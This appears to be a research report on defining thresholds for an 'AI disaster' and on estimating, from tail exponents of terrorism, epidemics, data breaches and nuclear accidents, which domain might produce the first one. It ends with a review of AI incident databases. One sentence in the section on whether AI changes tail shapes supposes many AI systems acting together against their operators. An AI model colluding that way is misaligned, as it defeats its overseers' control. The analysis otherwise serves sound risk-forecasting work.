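The OECD (2024) defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. The same blackout could therefore be a disaster on a small island but not in a large country with spare generators. This definition is closer to the everyday meaning of "disaster" than one with a numerical threshold, but two forecasters could easily disagree about whether an event had met it.

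Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked experts to judge 24 AI risks on a five-level scale. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the levels to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. The scale, published by MIT FutureTech, describes the levels separately for ten types of harm, and an event that causes several types is rated by the most severe. The fourth level, "severe", covers from about 100 deaths to a million, or from $100 million to $10 billion in losses. It also includes a privacy breach affecting more than a million people, so a leak from a popular chatbot could get the same rating as an attack that killed thousands.

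"Catastrophic", the fifth level, starts at $100 billion, which leaves losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. An expert who expects a $50 billion cyberattack has to round it up or down. In a domain with a tail exponent of 0.8, like the earlier cyberattack example, about 84% of losses above $10 billion fall in this gap. Rounding them all up would make catastrophic losses about six times as frequent as rounding them all down. The gap creates more uncertainty in domains with thinner tails, such as software failures, where the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is about 32.

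### Forecasting questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions about disasters "precipitated by AI malfunction" before 2032. One requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage, and the other at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, both in 2021 dollars. Other questions cover only one domain. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, also on Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. A question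 like this can help estimate the rate of disasters in that domain, but it cannot show which domain will have the first one.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* sets the threshold at $1 billion or 100 lives and counts each death as $10 million of damage. The question adds the two harms, so a plane crash that killed 60 people and caused $400 million of damage would just qualify. The same crash would not qualify under the smaller Metaculus question, because it meets neither criterion on its own.

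### Converting deaths into dollars

The $10 million rate is close to the values that US government agencies use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the lives it would save. Multiplying the deaths criterion by $10 million and dividing the money criterion by the result gives a ratio for comparing definitions. A ratio of 1 means that the two criteria are equally demanding at that rate. A higher ratio favours domains where disasters mostly kill people over domains where they mostly destroy money.

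| Definition | Deaths criterion | Money criterion | Ratio | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 2 | Single incident, frontier models, three behaviours |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 2 | Same as SB 53 |
| European Commission, AI Act | One death or serious harm to one person's health | No sum | None | Also covers infrastructure, rights, property and environment |
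| European Commission, Code of Practice | One death or serious harm to one person's health | No sum | None | Most capable general-purpose models |
| OECD, AI disaster | No number | No sum | None | Must test or exceed a community's ability to cope |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 10 | Used to choose which abilities to track |
| MIT FutureTech, severe | About 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | 0.1 | Highest of ten harm types counts |
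| MIT FutureTech, catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | 0.01 | Highest of ten harm types counts |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | At least 50 | $100 billion | 200 | AI-driven event |
| Metaculus, smaller question | At least 100 | $1 billion | 1 | AI malfunction |
| Metaculus, larger question | At least 1,000 | $200 billion | 20 | AI malfunction |
| Manifold | 100 | $1 billion | 1 | Single event, AI's own decisions |

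At $10 million per death, LEAP's criterion of 50 deaths is equivalent to $500 million, while its money criterion is 200 times as high, at $100 billion. Lethal accidents, such as a plane crash or a faulty update to self-driving cars, can therefore qualify more easily than financial losses. The catastrophic level of the MIT and Queensland scale favours financial and cyber losses, because its criterion of a million deaths is equivalent to $10 trillion, 100 times its money criterion of $100 billion. Almost anything that killed a million people would also cost more than $100 billion, so the deaths criterion would rarely decide whether an event reached that level.

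Each definition still favours the same domains even if a death is valued at $1 million, which raises LEAP's ratio to 2,000 and the catastrophic level's to 0.1.

With a choice of criteria, the exceedance rate of a domain is

r(deaths or money) = r(deaths) + r(money) − r(both)

The last term prevents double counting of events that meet both criteria. Suppose that AI-related transport accidents kill at least 50 people once every 20 years but never cause $1 billion of damage. Suppose also that cyberattacks are as frequent and costly as in the earlier example but never kill 50 people. With a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, qualifying accidents occur at a rate of 0.05 a year and qualifying cyberattacks at 0.08, so a cyberattack has a 62% chance of coming first. If the money criterion rises to $100 billion, as in LEAP, the rate of qualifying cyberattacks falls to 0.002 and their chance of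 coming first falls to 4%. If the deaths criterion then rises to a million, no transport accident can qualify and a cyberattack is certain to come first.

Definitions also differ in which people and which losses they count. SB 53 counts serious injuries along with deaths, so a train crash that killed ten people and badly injured 45 would meet its first criterion but not LEAP's. For financial losses, SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible, whereas OpenAI counts any economic damage. Much of the cost of a long blackout comes from factories and shops that cannot operate, and a court might not treat their lost sales as lost property. A blackout could therefore cost the economy several billion dollars without clearly meeting SB 53's $1 billion criterion.

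### What counts as one event

Cybercrime losses would pass several of these thresholds if added together. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, more than double the $10.3 billion of 2022. This is about 21 times SB 53's $1 billion criterion, but it covers a very large number of separate crimes, and their average loss was far below $1 billion. Under a single-event rule, AI could therefore make fraud far more common and cost victims billions of dollars a year without causing a disaster. Even the FBI's total for the year is only about a fifth of LEAP's money criterion.

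Without such a rule, the date of the first disaster would depend mainly on how long forecasters kept adding up small harms. The decline of the film and television industries, which Thomas predicted, would eventually qualify too. But someone who assesses incidents only one at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on millions of users.

The rule is also hard to apply when many losses have the same cause. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "single incident". If a faulty update made thousands of self-driving cars crash over a weekend, a prosecutor could call the update one incident, while the manufacturer could argue that each crash was separate. A similar dispute followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed insurance for two events, one for each plane, and the insurers argued that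 there had been only one. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, partly because their contracts defined an event differently.

Manifold's question excludes cumulative damage from multiple incidents, but one of its examples of a qualifying event is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. Those deaths could be months apart and in different countries, so the example makes sense only if harm with a common cause, here the same chatbot, can count as one event. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is broader still because it includes a "series of events". The European Commission (2025) quotes that definition in its draft guidance on serious incidents.

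This choice matters most for consumer products. Chatbots are unlikely ever to reach a threshold of 50 deaths if each suicide counts as a separate event, but they could reach it gradually if all the deaths linked to one model are counted together.

### Clauses that rule out whole domains

The two Metaculus questions about malfunctions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus and the chatbot did exactly what he asked, the resulting deaths would not count, however many there were. In the earlier three-domain example, a strict malfunction rule would exclude biological misuse and nearly all cyberattacks. Software failures would then come first at every threshold, even with the same underlying risks.

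Manifold's question excludes cases in which people use AI merely as a tool. According to a clarification from February 2025, a disaster counts if a person tells an AI system to cause it and leaves the detailed planning to the system, but not if the AI was only a research assistant. Under SB 53, expert-level help with a biological weapon is enough, unless the information was already publicly available in a similar form. The same attack could therefore qualify as a catastrophe under California law but not on Manifold.

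SB 53 is stricter about cyberattacks. Its second behaviour requires that no person meaningfully oversaw the model, so an attack in which a hacker approved every step would not meet it. Geoffrey Hinton's AI Chernobyl could be the work of people or of AI systems acting alone, and it might count only in the second case.

Definitions also commonly exclude market falls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, far more than any monetary threshold in this section, although nothing had broken. Manifold's question excludes falls in a company's share price caused by reputational damage, and temporary crashes like the "flash crash" of 2010, in which some traders' losses were others' gains. A crash set off by trading systems, a scenario Thomas considered, would therefore not count if prices soon recovered.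 A lasting financial collapse would be harder to classify.

Many definitions leave out most military uses of AI. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the US federal government, and the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for when governments should escalate an incident, and one of the first excludes military use and other cases outside its scope. On Manifold, however, an AI-led strike that its operators did not intend can count as a disaster. A forecaster who expects the first disaster to happen in a war needs a question that includes military uses.

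The definitions also differ in which types of AI they cover. SB 53 applies only to large general-purpose models, so it would not cover Michael Wooldridge's scenario of a lethal update to self-driving cars if the cars ran on a system built only for driving. The Manifold question also excludes simple, narrow-purpose models and ordinary software bugs. The EU's definition of an AI system is much broader and could include such a driving system.

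OpenAI sets two further conditions for the abilities it tracks most closely. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without frontier AI. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Sean Goedecke's AI version of Robodebt would probably meet neither condition, because Australia ran the original without frontier AI and a government can stop such a scheme and repay the money.

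### Low and high thresholds

A low threshold gives researchers more events to learn from. In the earlier example, software failures above $1 billion happen about once every 63 years, but those above $10 million happen about 16 times a year, so someone who forecasts the smaller failures can check the forecast within months. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) makes a practical case for studying incidents. Harmful AI incidents have surged, which suggests that current prevention may be falling short, and Hoffmann blames a limited understanding of how AI causes harm.

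Small events help predict large ones only when the two have similar causes. Forecasters can learn little about the chance of an engineered pandemic from a thousand wrong answers by a customer-service chatbot, and biological misuse may produce no small events to study. A count with a low threshold can also include unproven cases. Atherton and McGregor explain that the AI Incident Database records public allegations and does not independently judge every factual claim.

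One argument for a high threshold is that it draws attention to the most severe risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that these risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". If one death is enough to make an incident serious, the first serious AI incident has already happened, and it did not have the political effect that Hinton and Wooldridge expect from the disasters they have in mind. With a threshold of thousands of deaths, the first event to qualify is much more likely to be one that governments could not ignore.

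Deaths and dollars measure an accident's political effect imperfectly. The Hindenburg disaster killed 36 people, too few to meet a threshold of 50 deaths, and the airship cost far less than $1 billion. Chernobyl's early deaths would also fall short of 50, but the accident cost hundreds of billions of dollars over the following decades. A forecaster who expects an AI disaster like Chernobyl could reasonably use a financial threshold. For one like the Hindenburg, measuring lost confidence directly would make more sense, for example by checking whether customers abandon a type of AI product within a year of the accident.

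## What the record of earlier disasters says about frequency and severity

AI's record is too short to show how quickly harmful events become rarer as they get larger in each domain, so researchers study older dangers that resemble the harms AI might cause. Statisticians have estimated the tail exponent, α, for terrorist attacks, epidemics, data breaches, cyber losses and nuclear accidents. Terrorism has the thinnest tail, with an α of about 1.4. The main estimates for the others are all below 1, so a single event can account for a large part of all the harm.

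Some papers report these exponents as density exponents, which equal α + 1, so a density exponent of 2.4 means an α of 1.4. Others give ξ (xi), which is 1/α, so a ξ of 1.62 means an α of 0.62.

### Terrorist attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether an attack that large was an outlier. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The next deadliest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people. They removed 9/11 from the data and fitted a power law to the attacks that killed at least ten people, which gave an α of 1.4 ± 0.1.

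The formulas for exceedance rates give a rough version of their calculation. About 994 attacks killed at least ten people. The share of these that would kill 2,749 or more is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about one in 2,600, so the expected number over the 40 years is 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%. In the full version, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 new samples from the recorded attacks and refitted the curve each time, which gave 30%, with a 90% range from 20% to 40%. Across all the curves they tried, the chance was between 11% and 35%. An attack of that size was unlikely in any given year, but the record of smaller attacks was reason enough not to rule it out.

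The chance of a very large event also depended on the type of attack. Attacks on foreign targets made up only 12% of the database, but their α was about 0.9, and they alone gave a 48% chance of an event as large as 9/11. Chemical and biological weapons also had a heavy tail, but attackers used them so rarely that their chance of causing such an event in the 40 years was only 2%, compared with 37% for explosives.

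### Epidemics and biological attacks

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from 429 BC to Covid-19. Half of them killed fewer than about 76,000 people, but the average toll was 4.9 million. The power law fitted best for the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, with an exponent α of 0.62. One standard error either way gives a range from about 0.47 to 0.91.

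A second group, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), reached a similar figure from different data. For *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, they compiled a global record of the past four centuries and measured each epidemic by its deaths per year as a share of the world's population, so that a plague in 1650 and an influenza in 1918 are comparable. On this measure, they found an α of 0.71. The frequency of epidemics was much less stable than their severity. Marani and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920 has varied between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600.

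There have been far too few deliberate biological attacks to fit a statistical distribution to them. A religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 and killed none. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made several attempts in the early 1990s that caused no known deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The Japanese army's attacks in China during the 1930s and 1940s killed many more, but estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

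None of the peacetime attacks started an epidemic. A forecaster who applies an exponent of 0.6 or 0.7 from natural epidemics to biological misuse therefore assumes that a deliberate outbreak, once spreading, would behave like a natural one. The record of natural epidemics can't be used to estimate how often anyone would succeed in starting a deliberate one.

### Data breaches and cyber losses

Early databases of cyber incidents counted stolen records because few companies disclosed what a breach had cost them. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 breaches between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, and found an α of 0.7 ± 0.1 for those above 70,000 stolen identities. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) analysed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records and concluded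 that the tail was growing heavier, with α falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, disagreed with Wheatley and colleagues about the trend. They found no change in the size or frequency of 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015, even among breaches of 500,000 records or more. The security company Symantec had reported a 493% rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, but the rise falls to 282% after correcting for one breach that was much smaller than first announced. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no underlying trend, they saw a rise of 282% in about 18% of year-to-year comparisons. The two studies used different databases, and only Wheatley and colleagues included other countries, so both findings could be right about their own data.

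Converting stolen records into dollars can change the exponent α. In one formula that Edwards and colleagues used, the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power of 0.76, so α is divided by 0.76. An α of 0.7 for records becomes 0.92 for dollars, and 0.37 becomes 0.49. For a breach of 80 million records, like the one at the health insurer Anthem in 2015, this formula gives a cost of about $2 billion, while the other model they tried, a flat $201 per record, gives $16 billion.

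Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, avoided the conversion by using only incidents with a known financial loss. Of more than 132,000 incidents from 2008 to 2020, only 3,792 had the information they needed. Their estimates of α were below 0.5 for most types of incident. This sample is unlikely to be typical, since a loss that leads to a lawsuit or a fine is much harder to conceal.

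Fines may also explain part of the heavy tail. The 113 cases of unauthorised data collection had a median loss of $450,000, an average of $55 million and a total of about $6.2 billion. A single penalty like the $5 billion that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019 would account for most of that total. Few people would call such a penalty a disaster, even though it is a real loss to the company.

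The same data cast doubt on the common assumption that software accidents stay small. In the earlier three-domain example, software failures had a much thinner tail than cyberattacks, with an α of 1.5 against 0.8. Malavasi and colleagues recorded only 96 losses from errors in configuring or running computer systems, but these averaged about $46 million, compared with $25 million for malicious data breaches. Their statistical test did not distinguish between the tails of the various categories.

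### Nuclear accidents

Of these precedents, nuclear power comes closest to a complex technology with strict safety rules. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, covers 174 accidents since 1946 and measures them by cost. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, moderately expensive accidents became rarer, but the tail of the cost distribution became very heavy, with an α of 0.55.

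Fukushima alone accounts for about 60% of all the damage in that record. In a pure power law with α below 1, the largest event should account for roughly 1 − α of the total, so *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) infers an α of 0.4. The same paper argues that the very largest accidents are "dragon kings", bigger than even the power law would predict, because a радiation release escalates uncontrollably once it passes a certain point. If AI failures could escalate in the same way, the record of ordinary failures would understate the danger, even if the power law fitted that record well. However, the evidence comes from a handful of accidents, and the paper acknowledges that its tests lose power when it includes the 20 largest.

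The estimates for all five dangers compare as follows.

| Danger | Source | Years | Events | Measure | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and Woodard | 1968–2007 | 994 with at least 10 deaths | Deaths | 1.4 |
| Epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb | 429 BC–2020 | 25 above 200,000 deaths | Deaths | 0.62 |
| Epidemics | Marani and colleagues | From 1600 | Not stated | Deaths per year as a share of population | 0.71 |
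| Data breaches | Maillart and Sornette | 2000–2008 | 956 of all sizes | Records | 0.7 |
| Data breaches | Wheatley and colleagues | 2007–2015 | 619 above 50,000 records | Records | 0.57 falling to 0.37 |
| Cyber losses | Malavasi and colleagues | 2008–2020 | 3,792 of all sizes | Dollars | Mostly below 0.5 |
| Nuclear accidents | *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* | From 1946 | 174 of all sizes | Dollars | 0.55 after 1979 |

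### How to fit a tail

The Hill method starts with a cut-off u and ignores every event below it. For each of the n events that remain, with severities x₁ to xₙ, the analyst divides the severity by u and takes the natural logarithm. The estimate of α is one divided by the average of those logarithms:

α = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

Suppose five events are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 20 times the cut-off. Their natural logarithms add up to 5.66, so the estimate of α is 5/5.66, or 0.88. Without the largest event, it would be 1.5. If the largest event had been 200 times the cut-off, it would be 0.63. In a small sample, one event can therefore decide whether the tail looks moderate or extreme, and a domain that by chance has not yet had a very large event will look safer than it is.

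Larger samples reduce this problem slowly, because the standard error is about α/√n. With an α of 1.5 estimated from 30 events, the standard error is still about 0.27. An error of that size is enough to put software failures ahead of cyberattacks at $1 billion in the three-domain example.

The formula also understates the uncertainty. It gives an error of about 0.12 for Cirillo and Taleb's 25 epidemics, but their own figures imply about 0.2, because they estimated the scale of the tail as well as its exponent. Neither estimate includes the error from a badly chosen cut-off or the wrong type of curve.

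### The choice of cut-off

A low cut-off keeps more events but includes small ones that may not follow the same rule. In Clauset and Woodard's data, 7.5% of deadly attacks killed ten or more people, but the share would be only 4% if the power law with an α of 1.4 held for all deadly attacks. Fitting from one death upwards therefore lowers the estimated chance of an attack as large as 9/11 from 32% to 18%. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave an α of 1.9 above a cut-off of 39 deaths.

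The choice of cut-off matters even more for epidemics. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics and found an α of 0.34 above a cut-off of 33,000 deaths. The estimate kept rising as he raised the cut-off. An α of 0.34 implies that about one in five epidemics that kill a million people would go on to kill 100 million, compared with about one in 17 under Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62.

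### Power laws and their rivals

A steadily rising α suggests that the data may not follow a power law. Corral's alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. On logarithmic scales, its exceedance curve bends gently downwards but can look straight over a limited range. He simulated 72 epidemics from a lognormal, and they reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had read as signs of a power law. A statistical test favoured the lognormal unless he kept only the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths.

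Researchers have had the same dispute about data breaches. Edwards and colleagues tried more than 20 distributions on breaches of all sizes, and only the lognormal passed their test. They add that its tail is indistinguishable from the power law Maillart and Sornette had found when they looked only at large breaches. For terrorist attacks, Clauset and Woodard could not choose between a power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential, so they reported all three. The chance of an attack as large as 9/11 was 30% with the power law, 19% with the stretched exponential and 11% with the lognormal.

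The choice of curve matters more the further the threshold lies beyond the data. In Corral's two fits, an epidemic is more than twice as likely to kill 100 million people under the power law as under the lognormal, and about seven times as likely to kill a billion. The curves give similar answers for thresholds that past events have already reached, but forecasters have to use judgement to choose between them for thresholds far above anything on record, because the data cannot show which is right.

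### Physical limits

An α below 1 implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore rescale death tolls so that the world's population maps to infinity, fit the tail on that scale, and convert the results back. The rescaling hardly changes tolls far below the world's population. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, the method gives an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record, which suggests that the past 2,500 years were somewhat luckier than average.

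Most domains have no maximum as obvious as the population. Wheatley and colleagues estimated from their data that no breach in 2015 could exceed about 200 million records, and expected this limit to grow by half in five years. In 2016 Yahoo disclosed a breach of a billion accounts. It later raised the figure to three billion, ten times the limit they had projected for 2020. A limit inferred from past events mostly reflects the size of those events. Anyone who caps the damage from an AI failure needs a physical or economic reason for the cap, such as the number of people who use the product.

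### Borrowing a lookalike distribution

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes a way to use these records for AI. An analyst takes the distribution of losses from a similar process that does not use AI, adjusts it, and replaces it gradually as AI data arrive. Perrier's example is a warehouse that switches to AI-driven robots. The starting point is the known record of older picking machines. The analyst then assumes that a small fraction ε (epsilon) of failures come from a much heavier tail, to allow for rare mistakes that the older machines would never make:

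S_AI(u) = (1 − ε) × S_old(u) + ε × S_heavy(u)

At first, experts have to choose ε and the heavy tail. Once the robots have a record, the analyst refits the curve and tests whether its shape is still right.

A small ε can have a large effect. Suppose 99% of the software failures in the three-domain example keep their α of 1.5, and 1% come from a tail with an α of 0.5, close to the exponent for recorded cyber losses. Failures above $10 million become 9% more frequent, an increase nobody would notice in a year of data. Failures above $1 billion become 11 times as frequent, and the chance that one of them comes first rises from 16% to 68%. An analyst could therefore find that the lookalike closely matches several years of ordinary incidents and still be badly wrong about the first disaster.

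Researchers who study insurance for AI agents already have to borrow data from other kinds of incidents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,037 ordinary security incidents to check which kinds of loss its method covers, because no history of settled claims for AI agents exists yet. The paper also points out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial system. Borrowed incidents therefore have to match the setting where people use the AI as well as the type of mistake it makes.

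### Whether AI would change the shape of the tail

Critics can object that old records are no guide because AI will change both how often disasters happen and how their sizes are distributed. One AI model can repeat the same mistake for millions of users, and an attacker with AI help might hit targets that once required a government's resources. Clauset and Woodard's paper on terrorism drew similar doubts, even though AI was not at issue. In an *Editorial* for the journal that published the paper, Paddock (2013) reports that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and come from a single distribution. A published response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), expressed doubt that long historical trends alone could usefully predict rare events.

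History supports the part of the objection about frequency. Deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Such changes can greatly alter a forecast. Clauset and Woodard's power-law forecast for 2012 to 2021 put the chance of another attack as large as 9/11 at 12% if the world had 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% if it had 2,000, and 94% if it had 10,000.

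The shape of the tail has been more stable than the frequency of events. While terrorist attacks became 20 times as frequent, the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. Maillart and Sornette found that thefts of personal data grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off, yet the distribution of their sizes was the same before and after. Epidemics over four centuries also fit a common distribution of intensity, although their frequency varied widely and medicine changed greatly. A reasonable first guess for AI is therefore to change the rate but keep the exponent estimated from earlier disasters.

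The exceptions tend to involve concentration. The α that Wheatley and colleagues reported for data breaches fell as large internet companies gathered more records in one place. A fall from 0.57 to 0.37 nearly triples the share of breaches that reach 200 times the cut-off. Maillart and Sornette found that an organisation's largest losses grow as its size to the power of 1.3, so one with ten times as many employees can suffer a loss about 20 times as large. If thousands of companies replace their separate software with a few AI models, that concentration should make their failures heavier-tailed too.

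The nuclear reforms after Three Mile Island coincided with fewer moderate accidents but a heavier tail in the distribution of severity, so a fall in ordinary AI incidents would not prove to regulators that the risk of a disaster had fallen too. The frequency of nuclear incidents also changed with the industry's growth and its crises. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts 0.55 incidents a year in the early decades, 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two a year since Chernobyl.

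The objection therefore rules out borrowing a single α for all AI disasters, but it also shows which way to adjust the historical value. Where AI concentrates many users on one system, α should be lower than in the historical record. Where it mainly makes an existing kind of attack cheaper, the historical α is a reasonable starting point and the rate needs most of the adjustment. For harms with no precedent, such as many AI systems acting together against their operators, an exponent borrowed from epidemics or cyber losses would be little more than a guess.

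### Which domains the historical tails favour

Deaths give the clearest comparison. The next table extends Clauset and Woodard's power law for terrorist attacks. For epidemics, it uses Corral's lognormal fit and assumes the 72 epidemics were spread evenly over 2,450 years. The table probably overstates the waits between epidemics, because chroniclers must have missed many early ones.

| Threshold | Average wait for a terrorist attack | Average wait for an epidemic |
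|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths | 1 year | Not in the record |
| 1,000 deaths | 25 years | 34 years |
| 10,000 deaths | 640 years | 45 years |
| 1 million deaths | 400,000 years | 160 years |

The two curves cross at roughly a thousand deaths. At a threshold of 50 or 100 deaths, like those in California's SB 53 or the smaller Metaculus question, the record suggests that attacks with explosives, fire or guns are the more likely cause. An AI disaster of that size would therefore more likely involve drones, vehicles or other physical systems than biology. Above ten thousand deaths, contagious disease is much more likely.

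Cyber incidents lead at low financial thresholds because they are so common. Malavasi and colleagues studied 3,792 cyber losses, about 300 a year, most of them well below $1 million. Their record lists losses by company, so it splits a shared failure such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 into many smaller ones. If forecasters count losses from a common cause as one event, cyber incidents have passed $1 billion several times since 2017, more often than nuclear accidents have. At a $1 billion threshold, cyberattacks and software failures are therefore likelier candidates for the first disaster, though the record does not show which of the two would come first.

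The precedents for a $100 billion loss are physical disasters. Fukushima cost several times as much as all 3,792 cyber losses combined, which total about $42 billion. The closest AI counterpart to Fukushima would be a failure of critical infrastructure that does lasting physical damage. Covid-19 is the precedent for losses in the trillions.

Biological misuse could be very rare and still be the most frequent cause of disasters at the highest death thresholds. About one in five of the recorded epidemics killed more than a million people. If death tolls from deliberate outbreaks had the same tail, one outbreak with at least 1,000 deaths every 80,000 years would be enough to match terrorism by ordinary means at a threshold of a million deaths. This estimate extrapolates the terrorism curve far beyond its data, but a lognormal curve would make ordinary attacks on that scale even rarer, so fewer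 outbreaks would be needed to match them. The weak point is the assumption that a deliberate outbreak would spread like a natural epidemic, which no peacetime attack has yet done.

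## What the record of AI incidents shows at each level of severity

Public databases list thousands of incidents in which AI caused or contributed to harm, and fraud is among the most common kinds. Very few entries come near 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. In those few, it is often unclear how much AI contributed to the harm.

### How the databases count and score incidents

The AI Incident Database is compiled from news coverage. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) explains that some reports come from public submissions and that all reports about one event form a single entry. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to Incident 1618.

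The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, which have caused harm, hazards, which could plausibly cause harm, and unrelated news. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. Eight of the first sixteen entries on its list at that time were hazards, including a bank chief's warning about job losses and a dispute over whether AI might halve the price of Bitcoin.

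In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed the hazards, merged the duplicates and added a third database, the AIAAIC Repository. They counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the two databases that people edit, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker assigns severity scores to the entries in the AI Incident Database. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how a language model produces these scores in two steps. The model first reads the news reports, summarises the event, lists the harms and chooses a domain. In the second step, it receives only the list of harms, because commentary in the reports had led to errors, and rates ten types of harm separately, including physical harm, financial loss, damage to infrastructure, privacy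 infringement and malicious content. Mylius does not claim that ratings are comparable across categories, so a 4 for privacy may not be as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

The ratings run from 0 to 5. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MIT and Queensland survey of 272 experts, adapted its severity scale partly from Mylius's work. Level 4 on that scale starts at mass casualties or a $100 million loss.

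The scores are rough. In spot checks, Mylius found that the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which two experts independently rated ten incidents and then agreed on a joint answer. Several language models matched the joint answer at least as well as the experts had matched each other. That was a low standard, because the experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

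### Which domains have the most incidents

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the tracker's counts for 10 June 2026.

| Domain in the tracker | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
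| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the *AI Incident Tracker*, classifies the vast majority of incidents involving "malicious actors" as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and very few from recent years as cyberattacks. Booth reports that incidents with malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022, and that deepfake videos, which use AI to imitate real people, have featured in more incidents since 2023 than self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Over the same period, the share of incidents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes to unreliable or incapable systems has fallen.

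Most of these frauds are small. Atherton's list includes a $13,000 extortion that used an imitation of a daughter's voice, a cryptocurrency scam that cost an Ontario pensioner nearly $1 million and, at the upper end, a software platform whose users took $75 million from victims. That total would have to be about 13 times as large to reach $1 billion, and it came from many separate scams, which a single-event rule would not add together. According to the OECD's monitor, a syndicate in Taiwan that disguised its callers' voices with AI took about $30 million from more than 20,000 people, or roughly $1,500 each.

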